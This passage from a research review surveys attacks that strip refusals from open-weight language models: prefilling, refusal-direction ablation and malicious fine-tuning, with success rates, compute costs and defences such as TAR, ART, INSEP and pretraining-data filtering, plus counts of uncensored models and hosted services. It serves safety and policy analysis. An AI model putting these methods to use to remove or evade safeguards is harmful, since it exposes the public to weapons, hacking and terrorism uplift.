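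*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, similarly argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, because people who run models on their own machines can manipulate prompts or internal activity with much less compute. Kuo and colleagues tested a simple attack of this kind, in which the user writes the first words of the model's answer. It raised the undefended 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on BeaverTails only from 13% to 20%, so weight editing was the more serious weakness.

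### Defences against weight edits

Other researchers have designed defences specifically against refusal-direction ablation. One defence trains the model to give longer refusals, which spread the refusal signal over more of the answer. According to *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), ablation lowered standard models' refusal rates by 70 to 80 points, and one small Qwen model then refused only 13.63% of harmful requests. Models trained on longer refusals still refused more than 90% after ablation, and their refusal rates fell by at most 9.1%. The training lowered MMLU scores by only 0.5% to 1.3%.

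The standard models remained fully coherent after the edit, but none of the extended-refusal models did. This helps a defender, because an attacker gains little from a model that writes nonsense. However, the high refusal rates apply to one standard edit, and an attacker could try another.

A second approach simulates the edit during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. Young cites a study in which this cut the edit's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. Another study in the same review reported a reduction of about 95% after removing the refusal direction at random moments during training, so that the model learned to rebuild its refusals. TamperBench included a model trained with the first method. After malicious fine-tuning, that model refused about as rarely as the undefended one.

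Kuo and colleagues developed a defence of this type, called ART, and tested it against both kinds of attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the success rate of the weight edit from 99% to 65% but barely changed that of fine-tuning, which was 76.6% without ART and 76.8% with it. Adding ART to TAR gave success rates of 67% for the edit and 43% for fine-tuning. This was the best combination, but it still gave weak protection. On a small Gemma model, ART also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from zero to 11%.

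A third approach misleads the attacker about where the refusal direction lies. Young reports that decoy signals cut the success rate of an automated editing tool on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaced the activity that triggers refusals with random substitutes and adjusted later parts of the network to recognise them. This raised the refusal score after ablation by only 2.16 points on Llama 3 8B. The gain on Gemma 2 9B was 14.70 points, but the model lost more of its usefulness. It also gave harmful answers about as often as before, so the extra refusals seem to have replaced few of them.

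Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tried to weaken the signal itself. Ablation works because harmful and harmless requests produce clearly different activity along the refusal direction. The researchers measured this separation as

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of harmful and harmless requests along the direction, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances, which measure how widely each group spreads around its average. If the averages are 6 apart and each variance is 2, d is 36/4, or 9. If training brings the averages to within 1 of each other, d falls to 0.25, and the difference between them tells an attacker little. Shrinking all the activity by half would achieve nothing, because the top and bottom of the fraction would both fall to a quarter.

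The model still has to recognise harmful requests to refuse them, so INSEP also trains it to keep its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests. If the training works, refusal comes to depend on parts of the network that the edit does not touch.

Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. According to their survey, researchers had tested each earlier defence of this kind against at most one form of ablation. Brugere's team also checked whether the edited models' answers were coherent and direct, because a harmfulness judge scores gibberish and evasion the same as a proper refusal. INSEP had the best average score on all eight models, but its own developers produced this ranking, so it needs the kind of re-test that TAR received.

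These results report how often a given edit succeeds, not how many GPU-hours a determined attack would take. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their comparison because they regard it as a separate threat. Unless the model also has a working defence against fine-tuning, an attacker can switch to it and use only the few minutes of chip time that Volkov reported. Young points out that newer edits that do not look for a refusal direction, such as the ARA method described earlier, could also make this kind of protection less valuable.

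### Withholding knowledge during pretraining

All the defences so far leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to block access to it. O'Brien and colleagues instead kept dual-use biology out of the pretraining data. For their models of 6.9 billion parameters, the 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens mentioned earlier take

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) = 1.24 × 10^19 FLOP.

This training would take 11 hours on an A100 at its peak rate. A real run at a third of that rate would take 33 GPU-hours and cost between $36 and $167 at late-2026 prices. Restoring the knowledge would cost at least this much, since the models withstood this amount of training.

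The table compares this test with the attacks discussed above. The times in the last three rows are based on the chip's peak rate, so real runs would take perhaps two or three times as long.

| Attack | Tokens | FLOP | Time on one A100 | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals from Llama 3 8B, no added defence (Volkov) | Not stated | At most 9.4 × 10^16 | 5 minutes | $0.09 to $0.42 |
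| 500 steps, the default test of TAR | 15 million | 7.2 × 10^17 | 38 minutes | $0.70 to $3.22 |
| 5,000 steps, TAR's original claim | 150 million | 7.2 × 10^18 | 6.4 hours | $7 to $32 |
| 10,000 steps on filtered models (O'Brien and colleagues) | 300 million | 1.24 × 10^19 | 11 hours | $12 to $56 |

The attack on the filtered models took at least 130 times as many FLOP as removing refusals from a model of similar size. The evidence doesn't support such a large increase for any other defence in this section. Even so, almost anyone could still afford the attack. If a model with 70 billion parameters needed the same 300 million tokens, the run would take 112 hours at peak rate and cost between $122 and $564. Larger models may learn from less text, which would lower that cost.

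Collecting enough training text may be harder for an attacker than getting the chip time. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 300 million tokens is 225 million words, or 2,250 books of 100,000 words each, and the text would have to be about the missing subject. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, removed refusals with only 100 examples.

The durability figure comes from O'Brien and colleagues' own tests, and TamperBench did not cover this kind of defence. The figure may be too high. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that researchers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while tests by other teams support only several hundred. Filtering will probably still last longer than TAR. Unrelated training restored the knowledge TAR had suppressed because it was still in the model, and a model that never learned a subject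 has much less to recover.

Filtering takes little compute. Casper and colleagues report that the filter used less than 1% of the compute for training the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. A developer may discover mistakes in the filtering only at the end of pretraining and then have to start again. The results also depend on how the developer filters. OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss.

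Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering training data works for whole fields of science but not for narrow scientific topics or for simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to answer harmful requests. Filtering cannot replace refusal training and does not make refusals harder to remove. Filtering out hacking knowledge is another open problem, because the knowledge needed to attack a computer system overlaps with that needed to defend it.

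Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that someone supplies in the prompt. Processing a 10,000-token document takes a model of this size about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, or less than half a second on an A100 at its peak rate. The user must have the right document but does not have to train the model further.

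## What a model can do once its refusals are gone

A model without refusals is only as dangerous as its knowledge and skill allow. Some researchers have tested models before and after removing their refusals, and OpenAI trained one to be as dangerous as possible. In OpenAI's tests, refusals blocked much of what the model could write about biology but almost none of what it could do in hacking.

### The safety gap

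FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has published software that removes a model's safeguards and tests the model before and after. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's "effective dangerous capability" as its ability to give accurate, usable instructions in reply to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this ability between the released model and the same model without safeguards.

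Measuring it directly would take realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. The researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore estimate the ability from two separate rates:

effective dangerous capability ≈ a × c

Here a is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and c is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. The WMDP questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The software also checks only which of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability, so a refusal can't lower the score. If a model scores 80% on the test and complies with 5% of harmful requests, the product is 0.04. If removing the safety training raises compliance to 95%, the product rises to 0.76, and the safety gap is 0.72.

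Dombrowski and colleagues compared five Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their refusals, mainly by fine-tuning each model on 51 harmful requests with answers. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of 283 requests about biological weapons, and the stripped ones with up to 95%. Removal barely changed the biology scores, which rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%. The gap between original and stripped models, measured by multiplying compliance rate by biology score, therefore widened as models grew. If the smallest and largest stripped models both complied with 95% of requests, their products would be 0.52 and 0.81. The Qwen 2.5 family showed the same pattern between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters.

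With safeguards in place, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 regardless of size. A developer who tested only the released versions would have seen almost no increase in danger from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

The measure can overstate what a model can do and understate the differences between models. Guessing gives 25% on a four-option test, so a model that knew nothing and complied with 95% of requests would score 0.24. Correcting for guesses turns scores of 55% and 85% into 40% and 80%, so knowledge doubled across the Llama family instead of growing by half. Choosing the right letter is also easier than writing instructions that work. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless substitutes.

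Multiple-choice scores also missed some of the damage from fine-tuning. On 100 harmless trivia questions, an automatic judge typically rated the fine-tuned models' written answers 10 to 30 points lower than those of the original models. The drop was smaller for larger models, and refusal-direction ablation caused hardly any drop.

Removing the refusals takes little compute even for the largest model. If the 51 examples averaged 500 tokens, one pass over them with the 405-billion-parameter model would take 6.2 × 10^16 FLOP, less than the upper bound on Volkov's run with a model one-fiftieth the size. Memory was the harder problem. With eight H100s, Dombrowski and colleagues had to store the largest model at 8-bit precision to fine-tune it, and they could not apply ablation to it.

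Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the danger from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. The point about expertise is plausible, but computing power is less of a barrier for someone who rents it. Eight A100s could hold a model of this size in memory at 8-bit precision, and they rent for $8.72 to $40.24 an hour in total at late-2026 rates.

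### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers looked for the most harm that anyone could get out of gpt-oss-120b, rather than reporting how often the released version refuses harmful requests, as developers of open-weight models usually do. They trained away its refusals, then used reinforcement learning to make it better at biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to answer specialist questions while searching the web. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, contest problems that involve breaking into a test system to find hidden text.

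The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, the means to collect specialist data and a GPU budget of "7 figures USD". That figure is the attacker's assumed budget, not a report of what OpenAI spent on its own runs. At $2.35 an hour, the contract rate for an H100 in March 2026, $1 million rents about 426,000 chip-hours, or a thousand H100s for 18 days. That is about a fifth of the chip-hours OpenAI used to train the model. The full training would cost about $4.9 million at the same rate, also a seven-figure sum, so this attacker differs from a rival developer at least as much in expertise as in money.

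Improving a model's abilities takes more compute than removing its refusals because the model has to learn something new. A hundred examples can be enough to change whether it answers, but to get better at hacking it has to make long attempts, many of which fail, and learn from the ones that succeed. If it makes 16 attempts at each of the 264 challenges and each attempt takes 20,000 tokens, one round comes to 84 million tokens, compared with 50,000 for a hundred question-and-answer pairs of 500 tokens each. Reinforcement learning also takes about 10N FLOP per token, while training an adapter takes 4N, so the round needs more than 4,000 times as much compute as one pass over the pairs. The number and length of the attempts are assumptions, but the difference would remain large even if both were much smaller.

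Specialist data adds to the cost. OpenAI's researchers note that assembling some of their biology material probably took more expertise than a novice has.

They compared the result with o3, a hosted OpenAI model from 2025. In biology, they also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test of the fine-tuned gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
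|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four biology tests by SecureBio, an outside group | About level on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1 |
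| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Neither succeeded without hints | Not compared |

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but did not substantially advance them. The fine-tuned model scored below o3 in OpenAI's own tests, but SecureBio's tests put the two about level. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models, so they could be more dangerous after fine-tuning than the table shows. That makes the claim that gpt-oss adds little risk more convincing.

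Removing refusals raised scores in biology but not in hacking, where the released model had never refused the test tasks. In the test of long answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, and the fine-tuned one scored above human experts. Most of the gains in biology came from ending refusals and from web search. In hacking, web search helped in only 4% of cases, and the extra training raised scores on professional challenges by no more than the margin of error.

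The model failed at hacking because of ordinary mistakes, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI's researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but would probably attract attention doing so on somebody else's live system.

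Newer models have made this comparison out of date. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes, describes a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, which Moonshot was about to publish as an open-weight model, completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model, reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

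These networks differed from the ones OpenAI had used, and they had no active defenders. In a separate test of writing code to exploit software flaws, Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Even so, an open-weight model can now sometimes finish a kind of attack that neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete without hints in OpenAI's tests. The institutes tested Kimi K3 with its safeguards on, and these did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so someone who wanted to use it this way would not have had to pay to remove them.

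OpenAI's finding about gpt-oss still holds, but it no longer indicates what the best open models can do. The researchers had warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level even if no single release added much risk.

### Compliance without competence

Other studies have also found that removing refusals made models far more compliant but not much more capable. Young summarises one in which removing a refusal direction raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. As with gpt-oss, the model may have seldom refused the security tasks to begin with, in which case removing refusals could not have raised its score by much.

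In a second study in Young's review, edited coding models agreed to insert security flaws into programs, but model size limited how often they succeeded. In a third, researchers trained models to refuse harmless subjects, where anyone can mark the answers, and then broke the refusals with jailbreaks. Accuracy fell by up to 92%, but many of the weight edits described earlier lowered a model's scores on standard tests by only a point or two.

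Standard tests can miss changes in how an edited model makes decisions. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, asked two models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, and an abliterated version of each to predict whether 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the following week. The four models, given identical prompts, each made five predictions per share in each of 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600. The original models never refused, so any difference the edit made was a side effect.

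Abliteration made both models' predictions more optimistic. The edited Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. Both edited models also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to argue against their own decision. The edited Qwen model followed the formatting instructions as well as the original, so general damage is an unlikely cause.

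None of the four models predicted the market better than chance. The Warsaw index rose by 15.4% during the test, so a model that tended to predict gains could have appeared skilled. The edited Gemma model did better than the original in weeks when the market rose and worse in weeks when it fell.

Fafuła stated three hypotheses in advance, and the evidence firmly supports only the one about optimism. The prediction about low confidence failed. The test of uncertain language is exploratory because Fafuła finalized the word list after the run. The paper is an unreviewed draft. The same publisher edited both models, so the changes may reflect that publisher's method more than abliteration in general.

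Fafuła also had to discard a first run with the edited Gemma model because the model's outdated template garbled the instructions. Someone who downloads an edited model may get accidental faults like this along with the intended change. Predicting share prices is very different from planning a crime, but tests of an original model evidently do not fully describe its edited version.

### How the counter-terrorism pilot graded usefulness

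Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports a July 2026 pilot test in which two open models with their refusals edited out complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. The non-profit, which works against terrorist activity online, gave 27 models almost 2,500 prompts in total. If each model got an equal share of about 93, the 89% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

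The pilot scored usefulness separately from compliance. A response counted as useful if it gave "uplift", meaning help beyond what a person could easily find with a web search. According to Adam Hadley, the organisation's executive director, software ran equivalent searches and collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and the pilot then graded what the model's answer added. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, Hadley considers it necessary to check accuracy as well, because an answer that sounds confident but is wrong gives no uplift.

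This test is more demanding than counting refusals, but the 89% and 100% figures are compliance rates, and the press release does not report how many of the stripped models' answers gave uplift. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals and about a third gave uplift. If no full refusal gave uplift, about three-quarters of the other responses did. At that rate, 68% of one stripped model's responses and 77% of the other's would have given uplift. This is a rough guess, because the stripped models also answered requests that most models refused, and those may be harder to answer well.

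The usefulness grades also depend on how good the searches were, since a poor search makes any model look helpful. In subjects without an accuracy check, an answer could add to the search results and still be wrong. A 100% compliance rate is therefore consistent with the studies in which task scores hardly changed.

The unmodified models did not refuse everything either. Two Mistral models ranked among the lowest, along with the models whose refusals had been removed. When Tech Against Terrorism presented identical requests as research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Changing the stated purpose takes no compute, so an abuser gains less from removing refusals than a comparison with a model that always refuses would suggest.

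The organisation calls its results a conservative minimum because it asked only single questions in English and covered 26 of 151 types of misuse. Follow-up questions could well get more useful answers from a model whose refusals have been removed, though they could hardly make it comply more often.

### Which developers report removal tests

OpenAI removed the refusals from its open-weight model gpt-oss and reported the outcome. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model with published fine-tuning attacks from before its release. Hadley was therefore wrong, taken literally, when he wrote in July 2026 that his organisation knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had tried to remove its own safeguards and published the result.

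The claim is correct in a narrower sense. Hadley was calling for tests of resistance to abliteration, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning instead of editing the weights directly. OpenAI also set out to measure how dangerous the model could become. A developer could publish a thorough study of that danger without showing outsiders how much work it takes to remove the refusals.

According to both accounts, such reports are rare. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language-model families from 2025 and found no mention of tests of deliberate changes to the weights for nine of them, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. They point out that a developer may have run tests without reporting them. They chose the models from download figures for October 2025, so the survey does not cover documentation for later releases.

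Dombrowski and colleagues had found much the same in 2025. Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but published neither its methods nor its results. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 included a brief safety test, apparently of the model with its safeguards intact, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, was among the nine with no tampering tests in their documentation. It has since helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which lists removing safeguards as one of the main misuse risks of open weights. The framework also advises developers to set more cautious thresholds when they test the capabilities of open models before release, because they can do little to limit misuse afterwards.

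## Stripped models in circulation

Most people who use a model without refusals download a copy that somebody else has stripped, or pay for access to one on a server.

### The cost per user

If a removal costs R dollars and n people download the result, each download accounts for R/n dollars of the original expense. Volkov's upper figure for Llama 3 70B was $2.50. Over a thousand downloads, that comes to

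$2.50 / 1,000 = $0.0025,

or a quarter of a cent each. The same division gives 20 cents for Lermen and colleagues' budget of $200, and $1.25 for the generous allowance of $1,250 made earlier for editing the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.

A thousand downloads is a modest assumption. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) examined 8,608 repositories of modified models on Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models. A repository is an online folder that usually holds one model. These repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, or about 5,500 for each one with download data. The 20 busiest accounts served 85.8% of the downloads, but the repositories outside those accounts still averaged about 1,500 each.

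Sharing also weakens the defences described earlier. If a defence made removal a hundred times as expensive, Volkov's $2.50 would become $250, or 25 cents per download over 1,000 downloads. The higher cost protects the public only if it deters everyone who can remove the refusals and wants to share the result.

The user still has to download and run the model, which takes as much bandwidth and compute as the original would. A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up at least 35 GB, which takes about 47 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. Someone who already has the original needs to download only an adapter like Volkov's, which would take about eight seconds.

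### Counting the models

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report on WXXI News. The report also cites a finding that abliterated models on the site now outnumber those stripped of their safeguards by other methods. The finding comes from NCITE, a counter-terrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the Department of Homeland Security supports.

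Other counts include different sets of models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026, including repackaged copies. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) gives the number of models tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

| Source | Date of count | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
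| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories whose labels suggest weakened safeguards | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Modified models, repackaged copies, merged models and harmful training sets | 12,360 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with tags for removed safeguards | Over 6,500 |

The later totals are smaller because their definitions are narrower, so the table does not show a decline.

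Many of the entries are duplicates. 10a Labs found 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies of each original. If the 6,000 models in NPR's count had the same mix, they would include only about 1,800 originals. Keyword searches also return irrelevant models. 10a Labs used a language model to check its search results and discarded 30% of them, though no person verified the model's decisions.

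Most of the models are small. In the 10a Labs survey, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on laptops and home graphics cards. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection was 8.1 billion parameters.

Some uploads have hardly any users, and even a high download count is a poor measure of how many people use a model. Sokhansanj points out that one person may download the same model again for each new computer or rented server. The 8,608 repositories together had only slightly more downloads than a single ordinary model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which had 38.4 million.

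A model labelled "uncensored" may still refuse or fail to answer some requests. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models, which complied with 80.0% of them on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The judge counted partial compliance as compliance and nonsense as refusal. Most of the fine-tuning experiments reported higher compliance, although they used different questions and judges.

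All of these counts also miss stripped models that people never upload or that they share through channels the surveys did not search. The public totals therefore cannot show how many exist outside Hugging Face, and they overstate the variety of those on it.

Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many other stripped models stayed online. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account with 936 compressed copies disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs writes that other copies of those models remain.

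### From release to removal

Volkov reports that a high-quality version of Llama 3 70B without refusals appeared 20 days after Meta released the model in 2024. In a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the creator of a popular removal tool said he had stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google did not dispute that such removal is possible and called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

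Volkov's figure is the time taken to produce a public model of good quality, while the 90 minutes is how long one person says he took to remove the safeguards. The second figure also comes from someone with an interest in showing that the tool is fast. It is plausible for a small model, given the search times in Young's experiments, but it isn't evidence that the resulting model was of good quality.

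The evidence is thinner for large models. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism writes in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal, that people have stripped large open-weight systems within days of release. He also noted in July 2026 that nobody outside Moonshot could say how well Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would resist removal of its safety training. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and a startup was selling access to a stripped version by 31 August, which gives a firmer upper limit of 30 days.

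### Automated tools

According to 10a Labs, removing refusals before November 2025 required some programming and a working knowledge of language model internals. A free tool released late that year automated the work, including the search for a good edit to the model. Financial Times reporters used it to remove refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. They did not describe their machine in the article, so the time is hard to compare with the GPU-hours in earlier sections.

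10a Labs counted about 89 original modified models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

The tool probably does not explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, which leaves about 155 a month not attributed to it, well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those may also have come from the tool, because 21% of all originals carry no sign of the method used. Production may already have been rising, in which case the 22-month average understates the rate just before the release.

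The tool's creator claims that people have used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads. According to 10a Labs, people had made about 800 original models with it by early March 2026. The creator's claim dates from May and may include repackaged copies, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict.

Bengio and colleagues note that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. That is probably still true, since even after the tool appeared, 10a Labs found only about a thousand accounts that had published a modified model. But a user who lacks the skill can download one of those modified models instead.

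### Hosted access

Large models need more memory than most people have at home, but a hosted service lets people use them without that memory. In October 2025, hosted services rarely offered uncensored models. Sokhansanj found one among the 529 models on a major marketplace for hosted models.

The stripped GLM-5.3 belongs to Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto named after the technique. The company advertises AI that "doesn't say no" (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). Customers can use the model through a web browser or connect it to their own software.

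The company says the service is for defence. Security teams test systems by attacking them, and ordinary models refuse some of the tasks this involves. A co-founder said the aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers, according to SC Media's summary of TechCrunch's coverage. Some security firms find such models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves.

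At launch, the service had no robust identity verification, so the company had little way to tell defenders from attackers. The service offers a moderation layer, but customers set their own restrictions with it. The company was also working on ways to prevent violence. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them to do harm.

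In October 2026 the company introduced a cheaper version, as Wright (2026) reports in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*. That same week, researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that about seven in ten websites use, and website owners were hurrying to fix them.

10a Labs found another company charging $0.20 per million input tokens for hosted access to an uncensored model. At that rate, a thousand 100-token questions cost two cents, not counting the charge for the answers.

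In July, Hadley warned of a stripped frontier model offered from a permissive jurisdiction to anyone with an account. Abliteration operates from California, where authorities can at least reach it. It can close accounts itself, but that is of limited use if it does not know who its customers are.

### The case for unrestricted models

The removal tool's creator describes AI as a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and says criminal use follows from AI being a tool. He objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable, and told NPR that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their advantage will become permanent.

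The comparison with a search engine works best for questions whose answers are already easy to find. It is weaker when a model writes working code or adapts a plan to someone's circumstances. The argument about power concerns who sets the safeguards, so better safeguards would not answer it, and it does not depend on the search engine comparison.

Other reasons are more practical. Users complain that ordinary chatbots refuse innocent requests. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that unrestricted models can help catch criminals and support security research. NCITE's Samuel Hunter said police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosts the removal tool, allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and benefits security researchers.

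Hadley also supports publishing weights, citing privacy, cost and independence from foreign suppliers. He argues for open models whose safeguards hold, so his case does not extend to stripped ones.

### Evidence of misuse

Direct evidence of crimes involving stripped models is sparse and mostly anecdotal. NPR reports that several accounts on X claimed to have made pornography with abliterated models. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended the removal tool to a user who wanted help with scam calls. In a chat room for supporters of Islamic State, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. None of these reports shows that a stripped model helped anyone complete a crime, and the last does not identify the model.

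Software built on such models provides more systematic evidence. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly run malicious services on uncensored models. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models and classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were built for hacking, fraud, malware or similar abuse. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful ends. An automatic classifier made these judgements without human checks, and a published program is evidence of its author's intent but not of successful use.

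New applications of this kind rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the automated removal tool appeared, and 10a Labs links it to the growth of a service that makes modified models easy to install. Convenience for users may therefore matter more than the number of models available.

Incidents involving any kind of AI are a separate and much larger category. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker lists more than 30 cases in which AI provided practical help with a real plot or attack, involving at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. Hadley gives no separate figure for stripped models, and people have also used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence. The total therefore cannot measure the harm done by removing refusals, and some of the deaths might have happened even without AI.

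At a congressional workshop in April, NCITE researchers and students showed lawmakers the harmful answers that uncensored models can produce (NCITE, 2026). Hunter told NPR that he worried most about the encouragement some abliterated models give, which could draw an isolated person further towards violence. That danger is plausible, but a demonstration cannot establish how often it happens.

The shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, because a model on a private computer sends no records to its developer, and arrests and prosecutions may come months or years after the conduct. Hadley argues that stripped models suit terrorists because they are cheap, simple and hard to detect, but he also writes that adoption of new technology is slow and that terrorist groups are not obviously quicker at it than anyone else. He was responding to Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, who had argued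 in the same journal that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they do, and that many of the predicted threats remain hypothetical.

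## Compute thresholds in laws and treaty drafts

Legislators in Europe and the United States use training compute to decide which AI developers have safety duties, and one group of researchers has drafted a treaty that would ban training above a fixed amount. Volkov's removal of refusals from Llama 3 70B took an estimated 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP at most. The lowest threshold in these laws and the treaty draft is about 12,000 times that figure.

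### The European Union's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. *AI Act Documents*, an online copy of the legislation, still lists this threshold. The rules became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

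Llama 3 70B took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, which is below the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another developer's model becomes legally responsible for the result, as its "provider", if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3 70B, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.5 million times the compute used in the removal run.

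The size of the model makes no difference to this test. If a model has N parameters, its developer pretrained it on D tokens and somebody else fully fine-tunes it on d tokens, the modification uses

6Nd / 6ND = d / D

of the original compute. Someone would therefore have to fine-tune Llama 3 70B on 5 trillion tokens to reach a third of Meta's 15 trillion. Volkov's run had room for about 3 million. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

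If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The lower threshold, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is about 40,000 times the compute used in the removal run.

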